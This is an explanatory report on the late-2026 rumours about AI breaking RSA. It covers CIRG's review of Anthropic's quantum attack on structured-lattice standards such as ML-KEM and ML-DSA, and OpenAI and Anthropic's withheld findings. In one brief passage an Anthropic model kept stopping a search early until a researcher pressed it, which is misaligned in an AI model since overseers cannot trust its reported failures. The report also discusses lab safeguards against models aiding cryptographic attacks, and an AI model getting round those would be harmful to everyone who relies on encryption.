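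The website listed a single entry under "Statements", titled "Forthcoming statement", with no subject or date. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* pointed out on 29 November that the website did not mention AI or name any compromised algorithm, and that nobody had established a connection between the group and the speculation. Otto also noted that CIRG had not explained how it would choose incidents to review, how it would publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

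Many people nevertheless took the empty entry as a sign that something terrible was coming. They had reason to watch Weis, who had worked on two of Anthropic's best-known codebreaking results that year. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability to break encryption* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduced a clarification he posted the day he shared the link. Weis wrote that CIRG was "an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group". He said he had shared the link because he liked the group's goal, and should have said so at the time. He added that his post was not an announcement and was not deliberately vague.

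Weis's clarification was about the group's independence and his reasons for posting. He did not say whether Anthropic had a result or whether CIRG was reviewing one.

According to 科技日报, the members of CIRG largely overlapped with the participants in a closed meeting on cryptography at MIT on 17 November. Andrew Curran, an online AI commentator, reported that the meeting's published programme had included a session on interpreting Anthropic's results, and that someone later shortened its title to "Discussion". Curran guessed that Anthropic might have made a major advance in theoretical cryptanalysis.

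The guess was right about the company and the kind of result, and nothing in the programme pointed to RSA. The meeting also took place near the start of the two weeks over which Martin says the rumours grew, so some of them may have come from people who attended or had heard about it, with details lost as the story spread. Nobody has shown this, however.

Knodel found it ironic that a group set up to give measured advice had fuelled the speculation. She thought people had mistaken proper coordination among cryptographers for evidence of catastrophe. This is fair to CIRG but a little harsh on the people who were guessing. Cryptographers were coordinating because they had a result to discuss, and the forthcoming statement turned out to be CIRG's assessment of Anthropic's lattice papers. People who expected news from Anthropic were right, though nothing CIRG or Weis had posted suggested the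 end of RSA.

CIRG might have avoided some of the trouble by leaving the entry off its website until the statement was ready, or by adding a line on what the statement would not cover. But if that line had ruled out RSA, readers would have immediately asked about elliptic curves and then lattices, and after a few answers CIRG would have disclosed a finding that Anthropic had not yet published.

### Musk, the BSI and RSA-2048

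A few hours later, Elon Musk replied to a claim on X that a frontier AI lab might have found a way to crack RSA-2048, saying he had "heard this from a few people". Tangermann dates the reply to the weekend of 28 and 29 November, and 科技日报 dates it to 30 November. Time zones would explain the difference.

Musk did not say who the people were, how they knew or which lab they meant. He runs SpaceX, which develops AI models, so he may hear more gossip from the labs than most people. But the rumour had been spreading for two weeks by then, so his sources may all have been repeating the same posts. Unlike Aaronson, he did not tell readers which parts of his information he trusted. His reply also concerned a specific standard and key length, which made it sound like a report of a particular result.

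On 30 November Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) told Reuters that its cryptography experts were "reviewing the matter intensively" and that it would give no further assessment until the review was complete. EconoTimes' *Germany’s BSI Assesses Musk Claim That RSA-2048 May Be Breakable* (2026) reported that the agency had opened its assessment after Musk's statement. If so, an anonymous claim was followed by Musk's reply and then by a government review, and nobody had added any evidence along the way.

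The review itself then became a reason for alarm. Tangermann's article carried a headline that the agency "Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked", but the BSI had said only that its experts were looking into a claim, as a cybersecurity agency should when a claim is this serious, however weak the evidence. Tangermann also mentioned that the BSI had raised its assessment of the threat to IT systems to "tense to critical" earlier in the month. That assessment covered IT security in general and came more than a week before Musk's post, so it is not evidence about RSA.

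*BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) gave a more accurate account on the same day, reporting that the BSI was reviewing the claim and that no public evidence showed anyone had cracked RSA-2048. The cybersecurity experts Reuters consulted were also sceptical. Press coverage up to 5 December mentions no conclusion from the BSI, so its review is not evidence for or against the rumour.

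It is unclear what the BSI could have examined, since there was no paper, program or named source. It might have asked the labs or its counterparts in other governments, but it did not say whether it had.

Anyone who could factor numbers of this size could have proved it by publishing the prime factors of RSA-2048. That is also the name of a particular number on the same list of challenges as RSA-896, and nobody has published its factors. Anyone could check them by multiplying them together, and they would reveal nothing about the method. Nobody published them in November. This is weak evidence against the rumour, because a lab that wanted to give people time to replace their encryption would have good reason not to reveal that it could already break it. But the people spreading the rumour as fact could have been asked for this proof, and they didn't have it.

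America 2.0 sensibly set out in advance a four-step scale for rating the evidence that RSA was broken. A rumour alone rated "low". A published method or lab statement that outsiders had not yet checked would rate "mixed". A method that outside cryptographers had verified, or a repeatable demonstration on a key of non-trivial size, would rate "credible". Only breaks of real keys that others could repeat would rate "confirmed". On 29 November, after Weis's post had made CIRG widely known, the rating was still "low".

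Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, wrote on 5 December that much of the early talk looked in hindsight like a misinterpretation of Aaronson. This seems right about the factoring rumour, although some of the talk came before Aaronson's post. Mowshowitz also wrote that the broader rumours, about labs holding discoveries that could compromise encryption, had turned out to be more than rumours. In late November the two were very hard to tell apart, because most people who repeated the broad rumour also repeated the factoring one.

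### What the cryptographers said

The most widely quoted response came on 29 November from Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer and CIRG member. He wrote on X about a steady stream of speculation about AI labs breaking cryptography: "Some are blown up, others flat out wrong." Other reports, including the one in 科技日报, paraphrase this as a CIRG member calling some of the rumours exaggerated and others completely false.

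Vaikuntanathan chose his words with some care, or at least they fit what came out later. An exaggerated rumour is still partly true, and, as 科技日报 observed, he did not deny that the labs had made advances in cryptography. He also did not say which rumours were exaggerated and which were wrong, so readers could not tell from his post which description applied to the one about RSA-2048.

In the rest of the thread, Vaikuntanathan wanted researchers to use the most capable AI models to attack existing schemes before real attackers did, and he thought governments should pay for it. In a passage that Knodel quoted, he argued that cryptography can't depend solely on the hope that today's assumptions will survive AI. He called for considerable resources to attack those assumptions and find sturdier ones.

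His fourth recommendation, which Wheatley reproduced, criticised his own field. He wrote that cryptographers had often preferred efficient schemes to ones that rest on more cautious assumptions, and that where the stakes are high they should accept the slower scheme and look for speed elsewhere. He said there were too many examples to mention, though HAWK would be a fair one. He also wanted cryptographers to "have Plan B and Plan C ready before Plan A breaks."

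This advice would have been little help to anyone wondering that Sunday whether to worry about their bank account. But it shows that a leading cryptographer could think the rumours were mostly wrong and still think AI posed a serious problem for his field. Much of the public argument at the time treated these as opposite positions.

Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Nature that a company with a practical attack should announce that the attack exists, keep the details to itself and give the world time to move to safe systems. In late November no lab had made such an announcement. This silence offered some comfort, but only to people who assumed that labs would follow Yu's advice and would announce an attack as soon as they found one, which Anthropic had not done with HAWK. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic did something close to what Yu had described, though they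 did not name the affected algorithms.

Companies that hold or protect cryptocurrency had customers to reassure. Coinbase, a trading platform, wrote on 28 November that it had seen no specific, actionable information pointing to an immediate practical threat to modern cryptography. It added that public information did not confirm the factoring rumours, and that nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical break of a major blockchain's signature scheme. As far as anyone can tell, these statements were accurate, but they did not rule out a theoretical weakness or one that a lab had not yet disclosed.

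Coinbase also mentioned two developments that people could check: shrinking estimates of how large a quantum computer would need to be to attack current schemes, and an AI-assisted attack on a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. These were better reasons for concern than the rumours, but far fewer people were discussing them.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) and the same site's longer overview also relay some reassurance from MIT Technology Review. The magazine said that it was too early to assess the threat and that there was no evidence beyond rumour of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. It added that much web traffic had already switched to post-quantum key exchange and that iMessage and WhatsApp do not rely on RSA.

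The point about web traffic is valid but limited. An attacker who could factor large numbers could not read a conversation whose key was set up with a post-quantum method. But the point does not cover signatures, which still depend heavily on RSA and elliptic curves. The usual post-quantum key exchange also relies on lattice problems, and Anthropic was about to publish a new attack on those.

On 30 November, Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer in Paris, became the first person to say publicly that he had seen a copy of that work. He wrote on X that Anthropic planned to publish the result within 24 hours, called it "very significant" and said that it did not concern RSA. Separately, anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic was preparing an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption. They did not say whether the finding posed an immediate threat or how easily anyone could use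 it in practice.

Together, the two reports nearly settled what Anthropic would release later that day. Kobeissi had excluded RSA, and the Reuters sources had named the schemes meant to replace it. Neither report addressed whether any lab had anything else. People sometimes took Kobeissi's remark too readily as an answer to the whole RSA-2048 rumour, although he had described only one paper from one company.

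In his post of 30 November, Aaronson repeated that he had heard only untraceable rumours of anything more dangerous. He did not dismiss them entirely, because mathematical work that would once have taken decades might now take a few weeks.

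## What did Anthropic's lattice papers show, and how did cryptographers judge them?

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with a repeating structure. Its running time grows far more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had expected. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on problems of this kind. At the sizes those standards use, however, the algorithm is vastly slower than known attacks, which are themselves far too slow to carry out. Reviewers agreed that the algorithm endangered nothing in use but differed over how much it had weakened long-term confidence in the standards.

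### Two weeks of private review

Anthropic shared its results with several future members of the review group on 16 November, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reported that the US government received drafts the same day. Others in the field learned of the finding after the "Lattice Frontier" workshop at MIT in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The workshop was presumably the closed meeting of 17 November. By the end of the month, so many people knew about the finding that outsiders worked out the main paper's title before Anthropic released it.

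Three researchers who had seen the unpublished paper confirmed to NPR that the attack existed and called it completely impractical. They asked NPR not to name them because the draft was still private. One said that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise".

Unlike the HAWK attack, this one needs a large quantum computer, so nobody can run it to test it, and reviewers had to check the mathematics. CIRG also used AI models to help make the attack more efficient before estimating the resources it would need, so its estimate is for a somewhat better attack than the one literally described in the draft.

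Careful checking was worthwhile because an earlier quantum claim about lattices had met a serious objection that summer. In August Daniel Simon, a well-known quantum computing researcher at Amazon Web Services, posted a draft with a fast quantum algorithm for a problem with known links to lattices. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) reported that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry answered with a theorem ruling out the approach. They knew of no repair that would get around the theorem but did not claim that none existed. Simon posted a revised version in October, and as of 11 October the three had not withdrawn their objection.

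Anthropic's paper fared better. Several of its advance readers had unusual expertise and a strong motive to find a mistake. Chris Peikert and Vadim Lyubashevsky, both members of CIRG, had helped introduce one of the affected problems in 2010, and Lyubashevsky had helped design the standards that rely on these problems. That work also gives them a stake in the standards' reputation, but the papers are now public and other cryptographers can redo the estimate.

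### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic released the papers late on Monday 30 November. The main one describes the quantum algorithm. According to Otto, three others strengthened the case for a slower kind of lattice cryptography that lacks the repeating structure. Unreleased Claude models produced the research as part of Anthropic's tests of what its systems can do.

The two standards most affected are ML-KEM, which two computers use to set up a shared key, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), Anthropic said the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". The company had tested whether the method could become a practical threat to widely used schemes and concluded that it could not.

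Anthropic also said that the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in both standards, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026). It still counted them among "the strongest public key algorithms available". These statements are compatible, because a scheme can be safe today and still seem less likely to stay safe for the next thirty years than it did a month ago. But Anthropic was assessing its own discovery, and an outside estimate of the resources an attack would need is better evidence than a company's assurance that its own attempts failed.

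Most web servers and browsers already use ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage and the remote-login program OpenSSH, according to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a review for the security company Trail of Bits. ML-DSA is less common, although some companies have begun signing software with it. Engineers hurried to replace key exchange first because recorded traffic could be decrypted later.

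### Noisy equations and repeating rows

Both standards rest on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Suppose someone picks a few hundred secret whole numbers and publishes many equations that involve them. If the equations are exact, anyone can recover the secrets with school algebra. In LWE, each equation's answer is off by a small random amount, and adding and subtracting equations in the usual way compounds these errors until they hide the secrets. Recovering the secrets then amounts to finding the lattice point nearest to a given point.

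In a generic lattice, also called an unstructured one, the numbers in the equations follow no pattern. With 512 unknowns and 512 equations, that makes 262,144 numbers. A structured lattice saves most of this by building many equations from one. The rule is to shift a row one place to the right and change the sign of the number that wraps around to the front. Starting from the row (3, 1, 4, 2), it gives

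(−2, 3, 1, 4), then (−4, −2, 3, 1), then (−1, −4, −2, 3).

The rule turns a row of four numbers into a block of sixteen. Mathematicians call the arithmetic behind it a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, because the length of the row is a power of two. That length is the ring's degree, n, which is 256 in both ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

A scheme can combine several of these blocks, and the number of blocks along one side is its rank, k. The resulting lattice is called a module lattice. LWE with a single block is called Ring-LWE, and LWE with several is called Module-LWE. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has rank 2 because two blocks of 256 make 512 unknowns. It needs only 1,024 numbers, while a generic lattice would need 262,144.

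Structured lattices save enough space and time to matter to engineers. An ML-KEM-512 public key is 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 bytes for the smallest public key in FrodoKEM, which has a similar security target but uses generic lattices. Computers can also do the structured arithmetic much faster.

An attacker may be able to exploit the pattern in a structured lattice. According to Ryan, the most practical attacks make essentially no use of the pattern, and cryptographers who use structured lattices assume they are as hard to break as generic ones. Anthropic's algorithm does exploit the pattern, and when n is extremely large, this makes a structured lattice easier for a quantum computer to break than a generic lattice of similar size.

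### Quasi-polynomial time

Cryptographers hope that the computation an attack needs grows exponentially. For Shor's attack on RSA, it grows only polynomially. Quasi-polynomial growth is between the two, but much closer to polynomial.

| n | Exponential cost, 2ⁿ | Quasi-polynomial cost, n^(log₂ n) | Polynomial cost, n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2³⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2³⁶ |

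These numbers only illustrate how the three kinds of running time grow. The running times in Anthropic's papers are far longer at the sizes in use. Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies the polynomial running time by 8, the quasi-polynomial one by about two million, and the exponential one by 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

If an attack takes quasi-polynomial time, a designer can still defend against it by raising n, but has to raise it much further for the same gain in security. The result surprised people because, as CIRG explained, if the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

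The "certain way" is important, because n is only one of the two numbers that set the size of a module lattice. CIRG gave the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in the rank. With the rank fixed, this is quasi-polynomial in n. When the rank increases, the cost climbs steeply.

The attack works far better on one long block than on several short ones with the same total number of unknowns. CIRG did not give the actual polynomial, but if poly(k) were k², for illustration, a lattice with 1,024 unknowns in a single block would take 2¹⁰⁰ operations to attack, while one with four blocks of 256 would take 2¹⁰²⁴.

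ML-KEM and ML-DSA use several short blocks. To reach a higher security level, their designers added blocks and kept n at 256. ML-KEM has rank 2 in its smallest version, 3 in the next and 4 in the largest. Keeping n fixed lets engineers reuse the same fast arithmetic at every level, and Anthropic's attack happens to be weak against schemes that grow by adding blocks.

### What the attack would cost

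CIRG called the scale of the attack on the standards as they are "galactic". The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, and under assumptions that favour the attacker. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about 10²⁷⁵ years to perform 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

The designers of ML-KEM-512 aimed to make it about as hard to break as AES-128, for which NIST's benchmark is 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. An attacker with a choice would use one of the older attacks, which run on ordinary computers, but those would fail too. Quantum operations are also much harder to perform than ordinary ones, so comparing the two exponents makes the new attack look stronger than it is.

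NPR misreported this figure, saying that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, and therefore more atoms than the observable universe contains. CIRG's assessment gives no basis for that qubit count, because its figure counts operations, and a computer can perform many operations one after another on the same qubits. Inquisitr quoted an MIT cryptographer as saying that the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", which is far smaller than the machine NPR described, though nobody is going to build either one.

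CyberScoop's article correctly explained that the attack is faster only in theory, but the summary under its headline said the research weakened the mathematics behind the standards "only slightly". That understates the change in how the computation needed for an attack grows with n, which is enormous, and overstates the effect at n = 256, where the best known attack needs as much computation as before.

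Ryan reached the same conclusion as CIRG with a different argument. The standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, much smaller than those at which the new algorithm would outperform older methods. The size of the random errors, the rank and the range of numbers allowed in the equations also affect whether an attack works. Anthropic wrote in the main paper that its attacks are not practical against the standardized versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

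Ryan added a third scheme, FN-DSA, which CIRG did not discuss. FN-DSA is NIST's name for Falcon, a signature scheme that the July attack on HAWK did not break. Like ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it uses structured lattices of low rank, but unlike them, it reaches its higher security level by doubling the degree from 512 to 1,024. Anthropic's result makes this kind of increase less effective. CIRG estimated the computation an attack would need only for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so its estimate does not show how close FN-DSA is to being broken. Ryan saw no break in any of the three but thought cryptographers should reassess the strength of the schemes' keys.

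Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack on any mainstream lattice scheme that works without a quantum computer. In a footnote, however, CIRG mentioned other recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and draw on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their running time grows only slightly more slowly than exponentially, a much smaller theoretical gain than Anthropic's quantum result, but they show that Anthropic's failure to find better ordinary attacks does not mean there are none.

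### How much confidence the standards lost

Aaronson took the bleakest view, in a post written on 30 November, before the paper came out. He said that if the result was correct, some of the main schemes people had been adopting as post-quantum "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", because Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for a quantum computer. He expected the field to fall back on generic lattices.

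Aaronson had raised this worry in 2022, when NIST chose its schemes. He asked people why they would "dance on the ledge" when they could accept larger keys and rely on a problem less likely to yield to a clever algorithm. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The practical answer is that people wanted the real savings from smaller keys, and the danger was still hypothetical. It is less hypothetical now, and Aaronson deserves credit for identifying the right weakness.

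Aaronson's reading was too broad, and he qualified it once he had the paper. In an update that Tsai reproduced, he called the dependence on rank the most important new information. He wrote that the effect on encryption based on Ring-LWE and Module-LWE might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence. CIRG was also more careful about the scope, writing that the algorithm covers "some versions" of the two problems. For theorists, Ring-LWE in the affected rings can no longer be considered exponentially hard for quantum computers, but the same applies to Module-LWE only where the rank stays small as the lattice grows.

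NIST gave the most reassuring answer. On 3 December it said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards" (NIST, 2026). It also said that it was "both prudent and urgent" for NIST and the cryptography community to re-evaluate their projections, given how quickly AI is improving as an analytic tool. NIST chose the standards, so it would find doubting them awkward, but CIRG's estimate supports its position on the schemes in their current form.

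CIRG's position falls between NIST's and Aaronson's. It thought it reasonable to expect a better version of the attack soon, but left open whether improvements would make real systems easier to break.

Most of the disagreement is over that question. People who remain confident can point to the size of the gap. To compete with the older attacks on ML-KEM-512, the new attack's exponent would have to fall from more than 1,000 to about 143, a reduction of at least sevenfold. The July attack on HAWK only roughly halved the exponent, even by the more generous estimate. CIRG had also already made some effort to reduce the computation the new attack needs, and its figure was still above 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

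However, the first version of an algorithm is often very wasteful, because its inventors are trying to prove that it works at all. Researchers have had little time to improve this one, and those now trying have AI systems to help them. Improving how its running time depends on the rank would reduce the exponent, where even a modest change has a huge effect. Before November, cryptographers could hope that the repeating structure gave attackers no advantage of this kind. Now they have to argue that it gives no useful advantage at n = 256, which is a narrower claim and a less comfortable one to rely on for decades.

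Neither side yet has evidence that would settle this. The gap makes a practical break in the next few years look very unlikely, even if somebody builds a large quantum computer sooner than expected. It is much weaker evidence of how the standards will look in twenty years. Anthropic described lower long-term confidence but no present danger, which seems about right. Ryan expected it to take weeks or months to work out the consequences for the standards.

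### Generic lattices and other alternatives

Anthropic found no improved attack on generic lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and its other papers strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG regarded this as "meaningful evidence" that mainstream schemes based on generic lattices would withstand quantum attacks.

A model's failure to find an attack on generic lattices is better evidence that they are secure if it searched for a month rather than an afternoon. In Anthropic's AES work in July, the model kept stopping early until a researcher pressed it to continue, so a failed search may reflect too little effort. CIRG seems to have had this problem in mind when it asked AI labs to report what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had put into each.

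CIRG recommended that users of the current standards continue adopting them and choose the highest security level each application can support. For ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a higher level means a higher rank, so the advice also adds protection against the new attack, which is weakest at higher ranks. NPR reported that a relatively simple change to lattice schemes could protect them if the attack ever became practical. It did not describe the change, but one of the researchers it spoke to may have been thinking of something similar to CIRG's advice.

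CIRG also encouraged combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both, and building systems that let engineers quickly replace one scheme with another. It strongly urged NIST and other standards bodies to prioritize a wider variety of public-key schemes, even if these are somewhat slower or need somewhat larger keys. NIST had already chosen one alternative for setting up shared keys, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes rather than lattices. The eight signature candidates left in its competition don't use lattices either.

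## What did OpenAI and Anthropic confirm on 5 December, and what did they withhold?

Anthropic's lattice papers concerned the schemes that engineers are adopting to replace older encryption. On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had also found weaknesses elsewhere, in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They named no algorithm and did not say how serious the weaknesses were. Three days earlier, the US government had warned about discoveries at AI companies, and a British official had since confirmed one, so the main news on 5 December was which companies had made them.

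The joint statement is five short paragraphs long, and Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published it with their own name first. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the companies had coordinated the statement with the Trump administration, after a week of mixed messages that had confused even security experts. The White House shared it on X along with a statement by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who stressed cooperation and American leadership. An unnamed US official said, "Bank accounts are not being drained."

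### What the two companies claimed

The companies wrote that their researchers had "separately" found the weaknesses "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. If two labs found them independently, a third could too. The companies hinted at this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote only that researchers made the discoveries while testing models. Some reports, including Constantin (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, credited the labs' unreleased models with finding the weaknesses. This may well be true, since Anthropic's models did most of the mathematics behind the HAWK attack and the lattice papers. In July Anthropic explained how long the HAWK attack took to find, what it cost and what the person in charge contributed. It gave no such account this time, so outsiders can't judge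 how easily someone with a similar model could repeat the work.

The companies said the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics", which makes them harder to repair than a software bug. In 2014, researchers found that attackers could make OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, send out pieces of its memory. A small correction to the code fixed this bug, known as Heartbleed, because the encryption schemes themselves were sound. A mathematical weakness affects every program that implements the scheme correctly, so users have to choose longer keys, if that helps enough, or change to another scheme.

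The companies added that the weaknesses "have always existed", so someone else could have found them earlier and kept quiet, although there is no public evidence that anyone did. The companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect encryption, which would expose messages recorded years ago, or only signatures.

They also wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. That assurance does not cover the lattice results from five days earlier. An organization that migrates may therefore be trading a weakness of unknown size for a published one that is nowhere near practical to exploit, which is a good trade on present evidence. NIST expressed confidence in its standards on 3 December, but it was responding to the lattice papers, and it is not clear whether it had examined the withheld findings.

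The companies said they reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also confirmed that the government's announcement of 2 December had referred to these discoveries. This had been uncertain because, as Martin (2026) pointed out in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had not made clear whether its warning was about the lattice papers, which Anthropic had published two days before. US agencies had already announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries to them, but only the companies have said that the disclosure was prompt.

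The companies called the withheld findings "unrelated" to the lattice papers. The two are easy to confuse because Anthropic was involved in both and news of each came within a week of the other.

| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What is public | The full papers, since 30 November | Their existence, with no technical details |
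| Schemes affected | Structured-lattice schemes, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Unnamed schemes in current use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Outside assessment | CIRG and others have published reviews | No published technical review |

Finally, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, because keeping a paper secret offers limited protection if a model could rediscover its contents. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

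The companies did not describe these safeguards. Crude ones could hinder cryptographers who attack schemes to strengthen them, because the mathematics is the same whatever the motive. Safeguards at two companies also would not restrain anyone using another developer's model.

The restrictions may also have been less voluntary than they sounded. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cited a 6 December Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown of AI cryptography research on the labs. The companies' statement had mentioned only consultation about disclosure. If the shutdown was in force when they published it, they left out an important fact about how the government was handling the discoveries.

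### What they left out

The companies wrote openly that they were not publishing their "methods or exact discovery timelines". They omitted several other things without comment.

- They did not name the algorithms, so an engineer cannot check whether a particular system uses an affected one.
- They did not describe the methods. Outsiders therefore can't check the mathematics or judge whether a similar approach would weaken other schemes.
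- They gave no figure for the size of the improvement. Even an enormous saving can leave too much work for anyone to carry out, as with HAWK-512, so readers would also need to know how much work remains.
- They gave no discovery dates. "In recent months" suggests that at least some of the findings were older than Aaronson's post of 25 November, but doesn't establish it.
- They did not reveal whether the two labs had found the same thing.

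The missing dates are the easiest of these gaps to narrow without helping an attacker. A company can publish a hash of a document, a short fingerprint that anyone can calculate from the document but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. Once the document is public, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had that exact text when it published the hash. Anthropic and OpenAI included no hash in their statement.

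Whether the labs found the same weakness matters because it helps indicate how many remain undiscovered. Suppose two proofreaders each find ten errors in a book. If nine of the ten are the same, they have probably found nearly all the errors in the book. If only one is the same, a standard estimate is that the book contains 10 × 10 ÷ 1, or about 100 errors, most of which neither has noticed. The two labs have too few findings for a calculation like this, and they probably search in similar ways, which would make overlap more likely. But if they found entirely different weaknesses, there would be more reason to expect further ones.

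News reports did not settle whether the two companies had found the same weakness. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) said both companies had independently discovered "the flaws", which could suggest that they found the same ones. The companies' own wording is compatible with their having found the same weakness, different weaknesses, or some of each.

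### What the press and the British agency added

On 3 December, two days before the joint statement, the Financial Times connected OpenAI and Anthropic to the US warning. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the findings the labs had shared with the government did not compromise the security of RSA-2048. The cryptocurrency news site bloomingbit summarized the report in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

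OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed their involvement in their joint statement but did not mention RSA. Constantin wrote that the statement confirmed the newspaper's report, but the claim about RSA-2048 still comes only from the two unnamed people, and readers can't tell how much of the mathematics those people had seen.

The claim is still plausible, because a practical break of RSA-2048 would be very hard to reconcile with the assurances that the companies and two governments gave. But the claim covers only one key length of one scheme. The findings might have nothing to do with RSA, or they might weaken it by too little to matter at that length. The claim therefore doesn't rule out a weakness in RSA or imply that the labs have broken some other scheme.

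Investors were left guessing what the findings meant for Bitcoin, which at one point on 3 December was down about 15% from the day before, at around $51,000. Bloomingbit attributed the worry about digital wallets to the unnamed algorithms, but added that there was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to derive Bitcoin's secret keys. This was accurate but only mildly reassuring, since the labs had published no evidence about any scheme.

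Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, added to the speculation. When someone on X asked whether RSA-2048 had been broken, Prince replied, "There are things worse than that," and then deleted the post. He did not answer the question, and his reply is poor evidence because he deleted it.

In another post, which Ma (2026) quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Prince confirmed that the company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal". He told organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. This planning advice covered both of the main families that post-quantum schemes are meant to replace, but it did not identify the affected algorithms. Ma inferred that the flaws "likely" affect those older systems, but the companies had not said so.

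The best confirmation from outside the companies came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on the record on 3 December that there had been a discovery and that it was "new" and "valid". He said it concerned algorithms "currently in use" and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research.

The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. He did not explain how the NCSC knew that the discovery was valid. Its own experts may have checked the mathematics, or it may have relied on American experts who had. His confirmation is therefore good evidence that the discovery is real, but it may not be an independent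 check.

Whitehouse also spoke of a single discovery, while the companies wrote of "weaknesses". The NSA may have told the NCSC about only one, or he may have spoken loosely. The difference is too slight to show whether the labs found the same thing.

### What "not an immediate threat" means

The US agencies, the NCSC and the labs all offered reassurance. On 2 December the US agencies wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NCSC's Whitehouse said the next day that "there is no immediate threat". The labs wrote that their findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

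Read literally, the American wording does not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets, and the labs' wording does not rule out an immediate threat to a government. Whitehouse's wording rules out both. Press offices may not have intended these distinctions. Still, the NSA directed its most urgent advice at the operators of the most sensitive US networks, and Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security". The NSA and Whitehouse both seem to have worried more about well-resourced states than about thieves.

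If the assurances are true, criminals cannot yet use the findings to empty bank accounts or read private messages on a large scale, the scenario that frightened people most in November. Whitehouse said that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and that the public generally "should not worry about their bank account security".

The assurances give no date by which the threat might become immediate and no reason why it isn't immediate now. An attack might cost too much for anyone to carry out, in which case people are safe until someone improves it or builds a better machine. It might also be affordable but known only to the labs and a few governments. People would then be safe only until someone else finds or steals it, which could happen without warning. The labs' decision to restrict access fits both possibilities, since others could improve even an impractical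 attack once they had read it.

The NCSC still asks British organizations to migrate their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. This is weak evidence for the more comfortable explanation, because the NCSC would probably have brought that date forward if it expected a usable attack within months. The labs' decision to move their own systems by mid-2027 is harder to interpret. They may be worried about these findings or about what their next models will find.

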